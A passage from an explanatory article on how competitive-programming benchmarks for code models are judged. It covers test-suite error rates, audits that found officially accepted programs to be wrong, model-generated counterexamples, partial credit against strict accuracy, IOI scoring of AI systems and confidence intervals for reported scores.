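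The TPR has the same limitation. A new correct program might print a valid answer in a form that the checker rejects, or use an unusual method that runs slowly on one of the tests.

### How many tests are enough?

For a fixed collection of wrong programs, evaluators can calculate a number of tests that is certainly enough. Luo and colleagues do this in TC-Bench with their grid of wrong programs and tests. The small grid below uses programs A and C from the largest-sum problem, and a program E that has both their faults. As before, 1 means the program fails the test.

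| Program | Ordinary list | All negative | Large sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (starts at 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C (32-bit sums) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E (both faults) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row for E is the sum of the other two, and the grid's rank is 2. Two tests, one with only negative numbers and one with large sums, are enough to catch all three programs. Neither is enough alone, because C passes the first and A passes the second.

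The same reasoning works for any grid. If the rank is *r*, some *r* columns can be scaled and added to make all the others. A program that passes the tests for those *r* columns has a 0 in each of them, so it has a 0 in every other column too. Any program that fails a test in the suite therefore fails at least one of the *r* chosen tests.

The rank is an upper limit on the number of tests needed. The earlier grid for programs A to D had a rank of 4, but three tests catch all four programs because D's misprint makes it fail every test. Given the ranks that Luo and colleagues found, a few dozen well-chosen tests could usually replace a much larger suite and still catch every wrong program on file.

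But the limit applies only to the programs in the grid. The two tests chosen for A, C and E use short lists, so they would accept the slow program B. Adding B to the grid, along with a full-length test that it fails, raises the rank to 3. The calculation also selects only from existing tests, so it can't produce a missing one. It is most useful for shortening a good suite or judging how many different mistakes a new suite covers.

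For the second purpose, Luo and colleagues choose wrong programs that overlap as little as possible. They measure the overlap between two programs by dividing the number of tests that both fail by the number that at least one fails. In the small grid, A and E have an overlap of one half, while A and C have none, so A and C make the better pair. Finding the best set for a large grid would take too long, so their software starts with a random set, makes whichever swap reduces the average overlap most, and continues until no swap reduces it further. It repeats this from other random sets and keeps the best result.

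They used the selected programs to compare five methods of generating tests with 13 language models. The best combination, Claude 4 with extended thinking using a method from LiveCodeBench, caught only about 60% of the wrong programs.

This isn't directly comparable with CodeContests+'s TNR of about 86%. In an ordinary collection, many people make the same mistake. If 90 out of 100 wrong programs share A's fault and the other ten each have a different one, a suite that catches only A's fault has a TNR of 90%, even though it detects just one of the 11 mistakes. TC-Bench removes most of this repetition and drops programs that fail more than 80% of the official tests, so a high score is much harder to get. It also leaves out programs whose only fault was being too slow, so it doesn't show how well the generated tests enforce time limits.

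The 2025 study *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, which introduced the TestCase-Eval benchmark, tested a narrower skill. It gave a model one faulty program and asked for an input that would make the program fail. Even the best model succeeded less than half the time.

Newer systems appear to do better. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 65% on a similar task in CodeHacker, although it had several attempts and could run code. The coding agent in Xie and colleagues' 2026 experiment caught nearly all the buggy programs it faced. But that small pool included repeated mistakes of the kind that TC-Bench removes, so the agent could score considerably lower on TC-Bench.

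## Does passing the official hidden tests prove a program correct?

No. An official verdict is usually the best evidence of correctness an evaluator can get, but in one large sample of programs that AtCoder had accepted, at least 4.4% were wrong.

### Mistakes that nobody expected

A test suite can prove a program correct only if it contains every legal input, which is occasionally possible. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (2024) uses an AtCoder problem in which a program must decide whether three numbers from 1 to 10 are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. A judge could run all 1,000 possible inputs. A program that only checks whether the numbers add up to 17 passes all four tests printed in the paper but fails on 72 other inputs, such as 5, 4 and 8.

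For the largest-sum problem, the number of possible full-length lists has over 930,000 digits, so the setters have to choose which ones to test. They pick inputs that expose the mistakes they expect, such as a slow algorithm or a narrow number type, and a program with a mistake they didn't expect can pass.

*Beyond the Verdict* describes two faulty programs that received full marks from the USA Computing Olympiad. Both made unusual mistakes. One solved a difficult counting problem about cows efficiently, then ran a needless loop over each group of cows with identical strategies. The number of steps in the loop is the square of the group's size, so 200,000 identical cows require 40 billion steps. The right answer for that input is zero, and the setters probably saw little reason to test it. The other program had to build a list whose blocks had given minimums and maximums. It used 0 to mean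 "no minimum given", although 0 was also a legal minimum. A 14-byte input asking for one number with a minimum of 0 makes it print −1 instead of a valid list.

### Who Judges the Judge

The first large study of such errors was *Who Judges the Judge* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2023). It covered 541,552 programs that AtCoder had accepted as solutions to 939 of its problems. The researchers ran the programs on additional random inputs and treated the majority output as correct. They found 3,440 bugs, and 43.4% of the problems had at least one accepted program that was wrong. If every bug was in a different program, about 0.6% of the programs were wrong. *TrickyBugs* (2024), a dataset by much the same team, contains 3,043 wrong programs from about 400,000 submissions.

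The official suites did very well on the usual measures of test quality. For 88.2% of the wrong programs, the tests ran every line, and for 78.9% they followed every branch. Program A shows why this isn't enough. Every test runs the line that sets its largest sum to 0, but the error only appears when all the numbers in the list are negative.

Mutation testing, a stricter method, makes small changes to a program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and measures how many of the changed versions the tests catch. For 32.5% of the wrong programs, the tests caught every changed version. So tests that are good at detecting new faults in a program can still miss one that was there from the start.

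The 0.6% figure is probably too low, because random inputs rarely expose faults like A's. The majority vote is also a weak point, because when most programs make the same mistake, their wrong output is counted as correct.

### Five agents write tests for 106 problems

Xie and colleagues, who ran the 2026 Codeforces experiment, also audited AtCoder's official test suites with stronger tests and stricter checks. They chose 106 medium-difficulty problems from AtCoder's beginner contests, leaving out any with more than one right answer. For each problem, they took the first 200 accepted C++ programs that compiled, or all of them if there were fewer, for a total of 20,375 programs by human contestants.

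Five coding agents then wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. Each agent saw only the problem statement and one accepted solution, not the official tests or the programs under audit, so it couldn't target a particular program's fault as a hacker would. Codex, OpenAI's agent, typically took 13 minutes per problem. It wrote its own wrong solutions for all 106 problems to help it find inputs that expose errors.

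| Agent | Model | Accepted programs shown to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 589 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 597 |
| Antigravity | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 576 |
| OpenCode | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 514 |
| mini-SWE-agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 528 |
| All five together | | 906 |

Codex's 589 make up 2.9% of the sample, and the combined 906 make up 4.4%.

Some of the faults show up on tiny inputs. One problem asks for the length of the longest piece of text that occurs twice in a string without overlapping. An accepted program prints 0 for "aa" instead of 1, because it handles the first letter in a separate loop and doesn't update the maximum there. In another problem, the input is a single number, and an accepted program prints 3 instead of 2 when the input is 3.

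### Certifying a counterexample

An accepted program can fail an agent's test without being wrong, because the test's expected answer may be mistaken or its input may violate the problem's constraints. Xie and colleagues therefore counted a failure only after checking both the answer and the input.

The expected answer was the majority answer of eight accepted human programs per problem, none of them a near copy of another. The agent had seen one of the eight, but one program can't form a majority. Using only one program would have missed 7.5% of the faults that Codex's tests exposed, presumably because it sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the program under audit. Three programs would have been enough to catch them all.

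Programs can agree and still be wrong, so the researchers settled disputes by brute force where they could. On one problem, brute force showed that a newly written solution was based on the same misreading of the statement as the wrong programs.

A validator checked that each failing input was legal. A language model wrote the validators from the problem statements alone. Each validator had to accept every official input and reject an empty one. The researchers also tested some of the validators on 354 inputs in a damaged format and 62 that looked normal but broke a rule, such as a "tree" containing a loop, and the validators rejected them all. A validator that is too strict would only make the count of wrong programs too low.

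### Why so many flags were false

Codex's tests first flagged 746 programs for wrong answers or crashes that the official tests had not exposed. Ten of these turned out to fail the official tests for being too slow, and seven had failures that didn't recur reliably. Another 15 were flagged for harmless differences in decimal numbers.

The largest correction, 125 programs, came from comparing the eight reference programs with a larger group of accepted ones. On one problem, the references disagreed with most of the other accepted programs, so the researchers withdrew all 123 flags there. Those flags would have raised the final count of 589 by about a fifth.

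Illegal inputs caused even more false flags among the other four agents. Of their programs, 1,094 failed only on illegal inputs. Such failures don't show that a program is incorrect, and counting them would have more than doubled the total of 906.

The remaining findings look reliable. The researchers checked each of Codex's 589 findings by comparing the evidence with a newly written solution or, for the 44 crashes, by tracing the cause in the code, and overturned none. One of them also checked 203 of the 906 findings by hand and found no mistakes, so it is unlikely that more than about 2% are wrong. Codex's 589 findings come from 74 of the 106 problems and form 578 groups of distinct code, so they are not copies of a few bad programs.

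### A minimum for one sample

The sample almost certainly contains more than 906 wrong programs. The other agents found 317 that Codex had missed, so a sixth agent would probably find more. Some of the 1,094 discarded programs may also be wrong, but the researchers didn't look for legal inputs that would break them. They also ignored programs whose only fault was being too slow, because they couldn't tell which of these the setters had meant to reject.

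The 4.4% describes only the sampled programs, not AtCoder as a whole. The sample contains only 8.9% of the accepted C++ programs for these problems, and the first 200 on each list may differ from the rest. Easier and harder problems could also have quite different rates. The gap between 4.4% and the 0.6% from 2023 doesn't show that AtCoder's tests got worse, because the two studies used different problems and methods.

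The audit covered only human-written programs, and the rate for model-written ones may be different again. If 4.4% of a model's accepted programs were wrong, excluding them would lower a score of 80% to 76.5%. The actual share of accepted programs that are wrong would depend on how often the model was right and how subtle its mistakes were.

### The official suite is still the best single judge

The same audit tested the agents on 26,682 programs with known logic bugs that AtCoder had rejected. The official suites caught 93.6% of them, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' suites and 82.7% for random inputs. The official suites kept all their tests, while the others were limited to 50 inputs per problem.

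The official suites caught only 93.6% of the programs they had once rejected. Most of the rest still failed by running out of time, which the researchers didn't count as a catch for any suite. Only 154 programs, or 0.6%, now passed all the official tests.

This comparison favours the official suites because it includes only programs that failed them. The sample of accepted programs favours Codex's tests, since every program in it had passed the official suites. So we can't rank the suites by comparing the 1,136 rejected programs that Codex's tests missed with the 589 accepted programs that they showed to be wrong. But each suite catches faults that the other misses, so evaluators should use both when they can.

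### Searching for faults in full-score programs

On the Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a Chinese site, users can "hack" a program that already has full marks by submitting an input that makes it fail. The site adds each successful hack to the problem's tests and rejudges every program with full marks. Full marks there mean only that nobody has yet found an input that breaks the program.

*Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the site's records to test how well language models find faults in programs. A model reads a problem and a wrong program, then writes a short Python script that prints an input to break the program. The harder set has 1,046 programs that had passed the setters' tests before a user found an input that broke them. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in the main comparison, broke 44% of these in one attempt. With up to 100 attempts per program, it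 broke 93 out of a sample of 100. By October 2026, GPT-5.5 could break 77% of the harder set in one attempt, according to *Beyond the Verdict*.

Xu and colleagues then tested programs with no known fault. They gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, ten attempts to break each of 4,854 randomly chosen full-score programs, and it broke 200 of them, or 4.1%. It broke 5.3% of another 5,060 programs, mostly for problems with many past hacks. The paper also reports a rate above 10% for this second set, apparently with more attempts.

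UOJ checked the new hacks by running them on its reference solution and on every accepted program. If the reference solution failed too, administrators investigated by hand. Some of the hacks went live on the site, and a few affected users then fixed their programs.

The 4.1% is close to the AtCoder figure, but this may be a coincidence. UOJ's problems are often much harder, and its users had already spent years adding tests. Both figures are also minimums that depend on how hard the researchers searched.

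Xu and colleagues consider checks of this kind too expensive for routine use. Checking a submission with many repeated attempts costs roughly a dollar, so checking the 100,000 or so submissions UOJ receives each year would cost about $100,000. Ordinary judging costs less than $500. But a lighter check of ten attempts with GPT-OSS-120B would cost less than a cent per submission, or about $630 a year, at the prices and response lengths listed in the paper.

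Newer systems succeed more often per attempt. *Beyond the Verdict* trained a 35-billion-parameter model called Arbiter to judge programs and find inputs that break them. Arbiter broke 51% of UOJ's harder set in one attempt, at an estimated $0.0045 per program, or $450 a year for 100,000 submissions. GPT-5.5 broke 77%, at about $0.29 per program. These estimates exclude the cost of input text and of running code, but price is no longer a good reason to skip a partial check.

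### When the official verdict is the answer key

Many researchers measure new test suites against official verdicts, so a suite that catches wrong programs the official tests accept can look less accurate than it is. If 44 out of 1,000 officially accepted programs are wrong, a perfect suite would reject only those 44. A researcher who trusts the official verdicts would count them as false rejections and report a true positive rate (TPR) of 95.6%.

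This nearly matches the 95.9% that Shi and colleagues measured for their strengthened suite on problems with one right answer. Faults that the official judge missed could therefore explain most of that suite's apparent false rejections, but someone would have to certify the individual failures to find out.

A wrong official verdict does more harm when software acts on it automatically. CodeContests-O, a 2026 dataset, improves its tests in rounds by running them on programs with official verdicts. Xie and colleagues point out that if a test breaks a program that the judge wrongly accepted, this procedure treats the test as faulty and changes it. The dataset can then lose a test because it caught an error that the official tests missed. CodeHacker avoids this problem by targeting only programs that the official judge rejected, but it therefore never looks for faults that the judge missed.

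In its evaluation, *Beyond the Verdict* treats an officially accepted program as correct unless someone finds a legal input that the reference solution handles correctly and the program does not. Arbiter's record supports requiring such a counterexample. Three competitive programmers read 400 of its diagnoses and judged 65 incorrect. In 37 of those 65, Arbiter had reported a bug in a program with full marks, but no valid counterexample supported the claim.

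## When does partial credit measure something?

Partial credit is informative when the points stand for something definite that a program can do. Olympiad subtask points meet this condition because a program gets them only by passing every test within the subtask's stated limits. The fraction of tests passed can separate two models that each solve very little, but it is unnecessary for comparing models that solve most of a benchmark.

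### The two APPS scores

Hendrycks and colleagues reported two scores for their APPS benchmark in 2021. Suppose a benchmark has *P* problems, and a model's program for problem *p* passes *s*ₚ of the *t*ₚ tests. The test case average is

(1/*P*) Σ *s*ₚ/*t*ₚ,

which is the fraction of tests passed on each problem, averaged over the problems. Strict accuracy is

(1/*P*) Σ [*s*ₚ = *t*ₚ],

where the bracket equals 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any.

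A model that solves 10 problems out of 100 and passes no tests on the others scores 10% on both test case average and strict accuracy. A model that passes one test in ten on every problem has the same test case average, but its strict accuracy is zero.

Hendrycks and colleagues included the test case average because programs often passed some tests but missed corner cases, so strict accuracy might hide improvements in the models of the time. The table gives their results for one program per problem. Each cell has the average, followed in brackets by the number of problems solved.

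| Model | Introductory (1,000 problems) | Interview (3,000) | Competition (1,000) | Average, all problems | Strict accuracy, all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | 0.57% (2) | 0.65% (1) | 0.21% (0) | 0.55% | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 0.1B | 5.64% (10) | 6.93% (10) | 4.37% (0) | 6.16% | 0.40% |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 7.40% (13) | 9.11% (21) | 5.05% (0) | 7.96% | 0.68% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 14.68% (39) | 9.85% (17) | 6.54% (0) | 10.15% | 1.12% |

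The strongest evidence for the average is in the competition column. No model solved any of those problems, so strict accuracy can't rank the models, but the average rises with size among the three that had trained on APPS problems (GPT-3 had not). The average is also less noisy. With 5,000 problems, GPT-Neo's strict accuracy of 1.12% has a standard error of about 0.15 points, or 13% of the score, while the standard error of its test case average is at most 4% of that average.

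The reasons for the higher averages are less clear. Some of the difference comes from whether the code runs at all. About 59% of GPT-3's programs for introductory problems had syntax errors, compared with about 3% of GPT-Neo's. Some of it may be luck, since a program that always prints YES can earn half the credit on a problem with only two tests. An evaluator could check for both by counting syntax errors separately and calculating the score of a program that always prints the same answer.

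On interview problems, the two scores rank GPT-Neo and GPT-2 1.5B differently. GPT-Neo leads on the average, 9.85% to 9.11%, but trails on strict accuracy, 0.57% to 0.70%. I wouldn't conclude much from either lead. The lead on strict accuracy is four problems out of 3,000, fewer than the nine false passes Hendrycks and colleagues found when they checked some of GPT-Neo's solutions by hand. GPT-Neo loses its lead on the average when each model gets five attempts per problem and keeps the best, scoring 13.19% to GPT-2 1.5B's 13.84%.

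### Why the Codex researchers dropped the average

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex on APPS. Codex was an early code-writing model, not OpenAI's present coding agent of the same name. They reported only strict accuracy. They thought the average had been used only to reduce the variance of the measurements, because the strict results were so low.

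They had another way to get a usable number out of a weak model, which was to give it more attempts. If *n* programs for a problem include *c* correct ones, the chance that a random choice of *k* includes at least one correct program is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model that gets a problem right twice in 1,000 tries scores 0.2% on it at pass@1 and 19% at pass@100. On the competition problems, Codex's score rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 3.23% with 1,000. That is still a count of problems solved, although more attempts also give false passes more chances to occur.

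Chen and colleagues did keep one kind of partial result, counting programs that gave no wrong answer but exceeded the three-second limit on some tests. Including these raises the figure from 3.23% to 5.85%. The higher figure is easier to interpret than a test case average because the added programs all ran out of time, as program B does on the largest-sum problem. But the figure doesn't show that they would have been right on the tests they never finished.

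Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that later research might need only strict accuracy, once models were capable enough. Yan, Gao and Liu (2023), in *A Closer Look at Different Difficulty Levels Code Generation Abilities of ChatGPT*, ran GPT-3.5 on 4,485 of the 5,000 APPS test problems, excluding those too long for the model. It passed 25.4% of the tests on average and solved 13.1% of the problems. Its test average was thus about twice its strict accuracy, down from nine times for GPT-Neo. On introductory problems, GPT-3.5 passed 37.6% of the tests and solved 30.1% of the problems, so most of the credit there probably came from complete solutions.

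The 25.4% isn't quite the same measure as GPT-Neo's 10.15%, although they appear in the same table. Weighting GPT-3.5's results at the three levels by the number of tests gives 25.4%, while weighting by the number of problems gives 26.2%. Yan and colleagues therefore seem to have pooled the tests, which gives a problem with 100 tests fifty times the weight of a problem with two. A model that passes both tests on one problem and none of the 98 on another scores 50% if each problem counts equally, but 2% if each test counts equally.

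### Partial credit during training

The argument about scores near zero comes up again when researchers train models by reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model writes a batch of programs for each problem, and the training favours those that earn a higher reward than the rest. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, used batches of 16 and rewarded only programs that earned full credit. If all 16 fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from the problem. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed would still distinguish programs that passed more tests from those that passed fewer.

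*Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the two kinds of reward. Rewarding the fraction of tests passed gave a clear advantage early in training. By the end, it was slightly ahead on pass@1 but behind when the model had many attempts. There were only 97 training tasks that one version of the model could solve and the other couldn't. So partial credit seems to help early in training but have little effect on which problems the model eventually solves.

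### What a subtask adds

Subtasks also give credit for incomplete solutions, but they group the tests. Take the largest-sum problem and its 20 tests again, and suppose the setters divide 100 points as follows:

- Subtask 1, worth 30 points, allows up to 1,000 numbers, each between −1,000 and 1,000. It uses the 14 ordinary tests and the two all-negative ones.
- Subtask 2, worth 30 points, allows up to 100,000 numbers of the same size. It uses those 16 tests and the two full-length lists.
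- Subtask 3, worth 40 points, has the full limits and uses all 20 tests, including the two with large sums.

A program gets a subtask's points only if it passes every test in the group.

| Program | Fraction of tests passed | Subtask 1 | Subtask 2 | Subtask 3 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (starts at 0) | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (too slow) | 90% | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| C (32-bit sums) | 90% | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
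| D (misprint) | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A, B and C pass the same fraction of the tests, but their subtask results differ. Those results support the claims that B solves the problem for up to 1,000 small numbers and that C solves it for up to 100,000. A legal input within the stated limits on which the program fails would refute either claim. No such input would refute "passes 90% of the tests", because that claim covers only the tests the setters chose. Adding 40 more ordinary tests would raise all three fractions to 97% without changing the points.

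The claims still depend on the tests. A fails only on all-negative lists, so it would have scored 100 if the setters had forgotten those lists, and 70 if they had put them only in subtask 1. The points also don't measure how much repair a program needs, since A gets nothing while B, which needs a new algorithm, gets 30.

IOI setters plan for this kind of credit from the start. Under its selection policy, the IOI's scientific committee rates proposed tasks on "subtaskability", meaning how many diverse subtasks a task can support, and treats a low rating as a strong reason to drop the task. The committee also tries to include at least one task a day on which it expects every contestant to solve a subtask.

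### Reading an IOI score

The best published AI result at the olympiad came from a system that Ficek and colleagues ran during IOI 2026, using Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC model. It scored 535.4 out of 600. The gold-medal threshold was 361.12, and the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, as People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) also reports. The run was unofficial and the IOI did not supervise it.

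The 535.4 is a multiple-attempt score. Under the IOI rules, a contestant may submit up to 50 programs per task, normally no more than one a minute, and sees the score for each subtask after every submission. The final score for each subtask is the best from any submission. In the rules' example, a first program earns 30 and 10 points on two subtasks and a second earns 0 and 40, so the contestant gets 70 even though each program earned only 40 in total.

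The system used these rules heavily, working in five rounds and submitting ten programs per task in each. In each of the first four rounds, the model wrote 200 programs per task, and software picked ten that differed from one another. The next round's prompt included earlier programs, their subtask scores, the best score so far on each subtask, and an instruction to pick one unfinished subtask to work on. In the last round, the model wrote 1,000 programs per task, and the system ranked them on generated tests before submitting ten. In total, the model wrote 1,800 programs per task, with up to 760 GPUs running at once.

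Ficek and colleagues give no single-attempt score for IOI 2026, but they give figures for the 2025 problems. The table shows mean points out of 600 for the general version of the system with two model sizes.

| Method on IOI 2025 | Nano-CC (30 billion parameters) | Ultra-CC (550 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| One program per task | 291 | 304 |
| First round, 10 submissions | 361 | 344 |
| Five rounds, 50 submissions | 468 | 502 |
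| Best of 200 programs, no feedback | 461 | 505 |

According to IOI Statistics, the 2025 thresholds were 252 points for bronze, 338.01 for silver and 438.30 for gold. Both models would have earned bronze with one program per task and gold with all 50 submissions. The version that competed in 2026 had different training data and ran in a compressed form to save time. It averaged about 317 points on the 2025 problems with one program per task, also enough for bronze.

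In the last row of the table, judging 200 independent programs and keeping the best result on each subtask gives about the same score as five rounds of feedback, but it takes four times as many submissions as the rules allow. Feedback let the system reach that score within the limit. On problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals, where the judge gives no subtask scores, Ultra-CC went from 9.0 to 9.6 problems solved out of 12 after two rounds and then stopped improving. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a bare accept or reject gives the model less information. That seems plausible, although the few remaining problems were presumably also the hardest.

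Human contestants get 50 submissions and the same feedback, so comparing the 535.4 with their scores is fair in that respect, though not in computing power. It would be unfair to compare it with a benchmark's pass@1 figure, which measures success on a single attempt. The lead over the best human isn't large relative to the variation between runs. After the contest, five runs of the general version on the 2026 problems averaged 521.7 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, so at least one finished below Xu.

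The same cautions apply to other olympiad results. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports that an OpenAI system beat all but five of the 330 human contestants at IOI 2025, also with up to 50 submissions per task. Scores from different years aren't directly comparable either, since the gold threshold fell by 77 points between 2025 and 2026.

### Are partial passes easy to repair?

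Another defence of partial credit is that a program that passes some tests needs only a little more work to pass them all. Yan and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT has the potential to turn partial passes into full ones. They showed GPT-3.5 each partly passing program along with the tests, asked four times for a corrected version, and kept the one that passed the most tests.

The number of problems solved rose from about 590 to 659. The published averages suggest that more than 1,000 programs had started as partial passes, so the four extra rounds repaired fewer than one in ten. (The paper labels the final strict accuracy, 14.7%, as a result for introductory problems. But 14.7% of all 4,485 problems is 659, and GPT-3.5 had already solved 30.1% of the introductory ones on its first try.)

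Even those repairs may make the model look better than it is. The share of all tests passed rose only from 25.4% to 25.7%, or by about 290 tests. That is about four tests for each of the roughly 70 repaired programs, so most of the repairs were probably on problems with very few tests. Yan and colleagues also noticed this pattern. A wrong program can pass a short test suite more easily, particularly when the model can see the tests.

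One of the paper's two worked examples also raises doubt about the tests themselves. The problem asks for a total over every possible ordering of a list. GPT-3.5's first program handled only one ordering and passed 4 of 16 tests. The repaired program goes through every ordering and passes all 16. But a list of 15 numbers has 1.3 trillion orderings, so the 16 tests must all have used very short lists. If the official suite includes long ones, the repaired program would be too slow to pass it.

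Yan and colleagues didn't try to repair the programs that failed every test, so their study also can't show that partial passes are easier to repair. They assumed that if a program passed no tests, the problem was too hard for GPT-3.5. But a program can fail every test because of a small mistake, as Program D did with its one extra word.

Newer work on program repair hasn't settled whether partial credit measures something. *Automated Repair of C Programs Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports complete fixes for 44.93% of its faulty programs. It also reports that about half of the previously failing tests passed after the model's changes, even where a complete fix wasn't possible, and calls this an enhanced starting point for developers. That may be right, but showing it would require measuring how much work is left, which a count of tests doesn't do. *VIBEPASS* (2026), which asks models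 to fix subtle bugs with or without a test that exposes them, counts a partial fix as a failure.

A proper experiment would take programs that passed different fractions of their tests, including none, give a model the same number of attempts to repair each one, and check the results on tests the model hadn't seen. If the success rate rose steadily with the fraction passed, that fraction would be a useful predictor of whether a program can be repaired, at least for that model and those problems.

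### When the answer itself has a grade

In some contests, answers vary in quality instead of simply being right or wrong, as assumed so far, and a graded score measures that quality. AtCoder's heuristic contests, for example, set problems for which nobody expects a perfect solution. A typical problem might be to find a short delivery route through 1,000 addresses. If the best known route is 1,000 kilometres long, a program that finds one of 1,100 kilometres is still useful, and a score of 1,000/1,100, or 91%, describes how well it did.

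Averaging such scores over many tests also makes sense if the tests are drawn at random from a generator that the problem statement describes. The average then estimates how good the program's routes will be on new inputs from the same generator. The fraction of tests passed on an ordinary contest problem doesn't estimate performance on new inputs in this way, because those tests aren't a random sample.

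The IOI also has some graded subtasks, where the judge can mark an output "partially correct". The score for a subtask is normally the program's lowest score on any of its tests, so 60% means that the program scored at least 60% on every test, which an average of 60% would not show.

Quality scores still require a checker. A delivery route that skips an address is shorter than it should be, so without a check that the route visits all 1,000 addresses, the program would get extra credit for the mistake.

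## How should an evaluator report programs that pass only some tests?

An evaluator should first report the share of problems solved, then list partial passes separately and explain what each count means. Suppose a model writes one program for each of 100 contest problems. Of these, 97 compile, 70 pass all the sample tests, and 52 also pass all the hidden tests. The average program passes 81% of its hidden tests.

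An evaluator could report the model's score as 81%, 70% or 52%, but only the 52% is the share of problems solved. The 70% is the share of programs that passed the sample tests, and about a quarter of those, 18 programs, fail a hidden test. The 81% is the average share of tests passed. The 52 solved problems contribute 52 points of it, and the 48 failures contribute the other 29 because they passed 60% of their tests on average.

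Leaving out failures also raises the score, to 54% without the three programs that didn't compile and to 74% without all those that failed the samples. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) treats refusals and incomplete programs as failures, which keeps the denominator fixed. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, also gave zero to replies without code, but when five requests to one model on one problem returned no reply, they dropped the problem for all 16 models in the study.

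### How precise is a score of 52%?

If a model solves 52 out of 100 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 42% to 62%. This is the plausible range for its success rate on a large pool of similar problems, assuming the 100 are a random sample from that pool.

This is a Wilson interval. The textbook formula gives nearly the same interval here but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If a model solves all 100 problems, the textbook interval has zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 96% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred problems. In simulations with 100 items, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson intervals contained the true value 95% of the time, compared with 91% for a plain bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty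 by resampling the results. With 15 items, the figures were 96% for Wilson and 69% for the bootstrap.

A reader may instead want to know how the model would do on the same 100 problems if it tried again. The US standards agency NIST warns in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* that common ways of reporting benchmarks can mix up different notions of performance. Zhou and colleagues gave their models 99 recent LeetCode problems five times each, under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Repeating a run therefore adds little information about how the model would do on new problems.

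With *N* problems and *R* runs of each, the variance of the average score on new problems is

(σ² + μ/*R*) / *N*,

where σ² measures how much the model's chance of success differs between problems, and μ is the average variance between runs of the same problem. For the same problems again, only μ/(*NR*) matters. In the study, μ was typically about a third of σ². At that ratio, a score of 52% from one run has a margin of about 10 points either way for new problems and 5 for the same ones. Five runs reduce these margins to 9 and 2.

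A common mistake is to treat the five runs as 500 independent results. This gives a margin of 4 points, about half the correct margin for new problems and twice the correct margin for the same problems. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval for new problems by only 14%, while another 100 problems would narrow it by 29%. The ratio comes from one benchmark at a setting that made the models' answers fairly predictable, so it could differ on other benchmarks or at other settings.

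Using suitable intervals, Zhou and colleagues couldn't separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking. Publishing the result for each problem helps with such comparisons. Suppose one model solves 52 of the 100 problems and a second solves 58. If the second solves the same 52 and six more, two equally good models would produce such a one-sided result only 3% of the time. If it solves 16 that the first missed but misses 10 that the first solved, chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

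### What the report should contain

Official guidance covers some of what a report needs. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from a network of government AI evaluators representing nine countries and the EU. It recommends that evaluators score every model in the same way, consider whether they have enough test items, and document changes to their procedure, but interpreting results is outside its scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary guidance released in January 2026, includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

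*s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), a benchmark of machine-checked proofs about low-level code, recommends fixing the time limit, hardware and number of submissions so that comparisons between models are meaningful.

The table shows a full report for the 100-problem run, with some invented details. Items marked "Inferred" follow from the evidence about partial passes and weak tests, not from published guidance.

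| Item | Example | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy, as the headline | 52 of 100 problems | Inferred; ICPC contests also count only full solutions |
| Confidence interval | 42–62% for new problems of this kind | Published: *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* |
| Count at each stage | 97 compiled, 70 passed the samples, 52 passed everything | Inferred |
| Verdicts by type | 3 compilation errors, 2 runtime errors, 31 wrong answers, 12 time limits exceeded | Inferred |
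| Source and number of tests | Substitute suite, 40 tests per problem | Published in general terms: NAAIMES |
| Error rates of the suite | TPR 98%, TNR 95%, measured on programs with official verdicts | Inferred |
| Language, limits and hardware | C++17, each problem's own limits, named processor | Published for proofs: *s2n-bignum-bench* |
| Attempts, selection and feedback | One program, no tools, no feedback | Published: Li and colleagues on attempts and selection; feedback inferred |
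| Partial score, if any | Test case average 81%, problems weighted equally, all tests run | Inferred |
| Version of the suite | Version 1, all programs kept | Inferred |

With the error rates in the table, the usual correction lowers the 52% to about 51%. If the judge had stopped at the first failure, 81% would be only a lower bound on the test case average, so the partial score would need a different label.

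### Why timeouts need their own line

Suppose the 12 programs that ran out of time gave the right answer on every test they finished. On a suite without large inputs, all 12 might pass, which would raise the score from 52% to 64%. Listing the 12 separately shows readers how much of the result depends on large tests and strict time limits. In ProBench, Yang and colleagues count both timeouts and wrong answers as "reasoning errors", so readers can't tell how many programs failed only because they were too slow.

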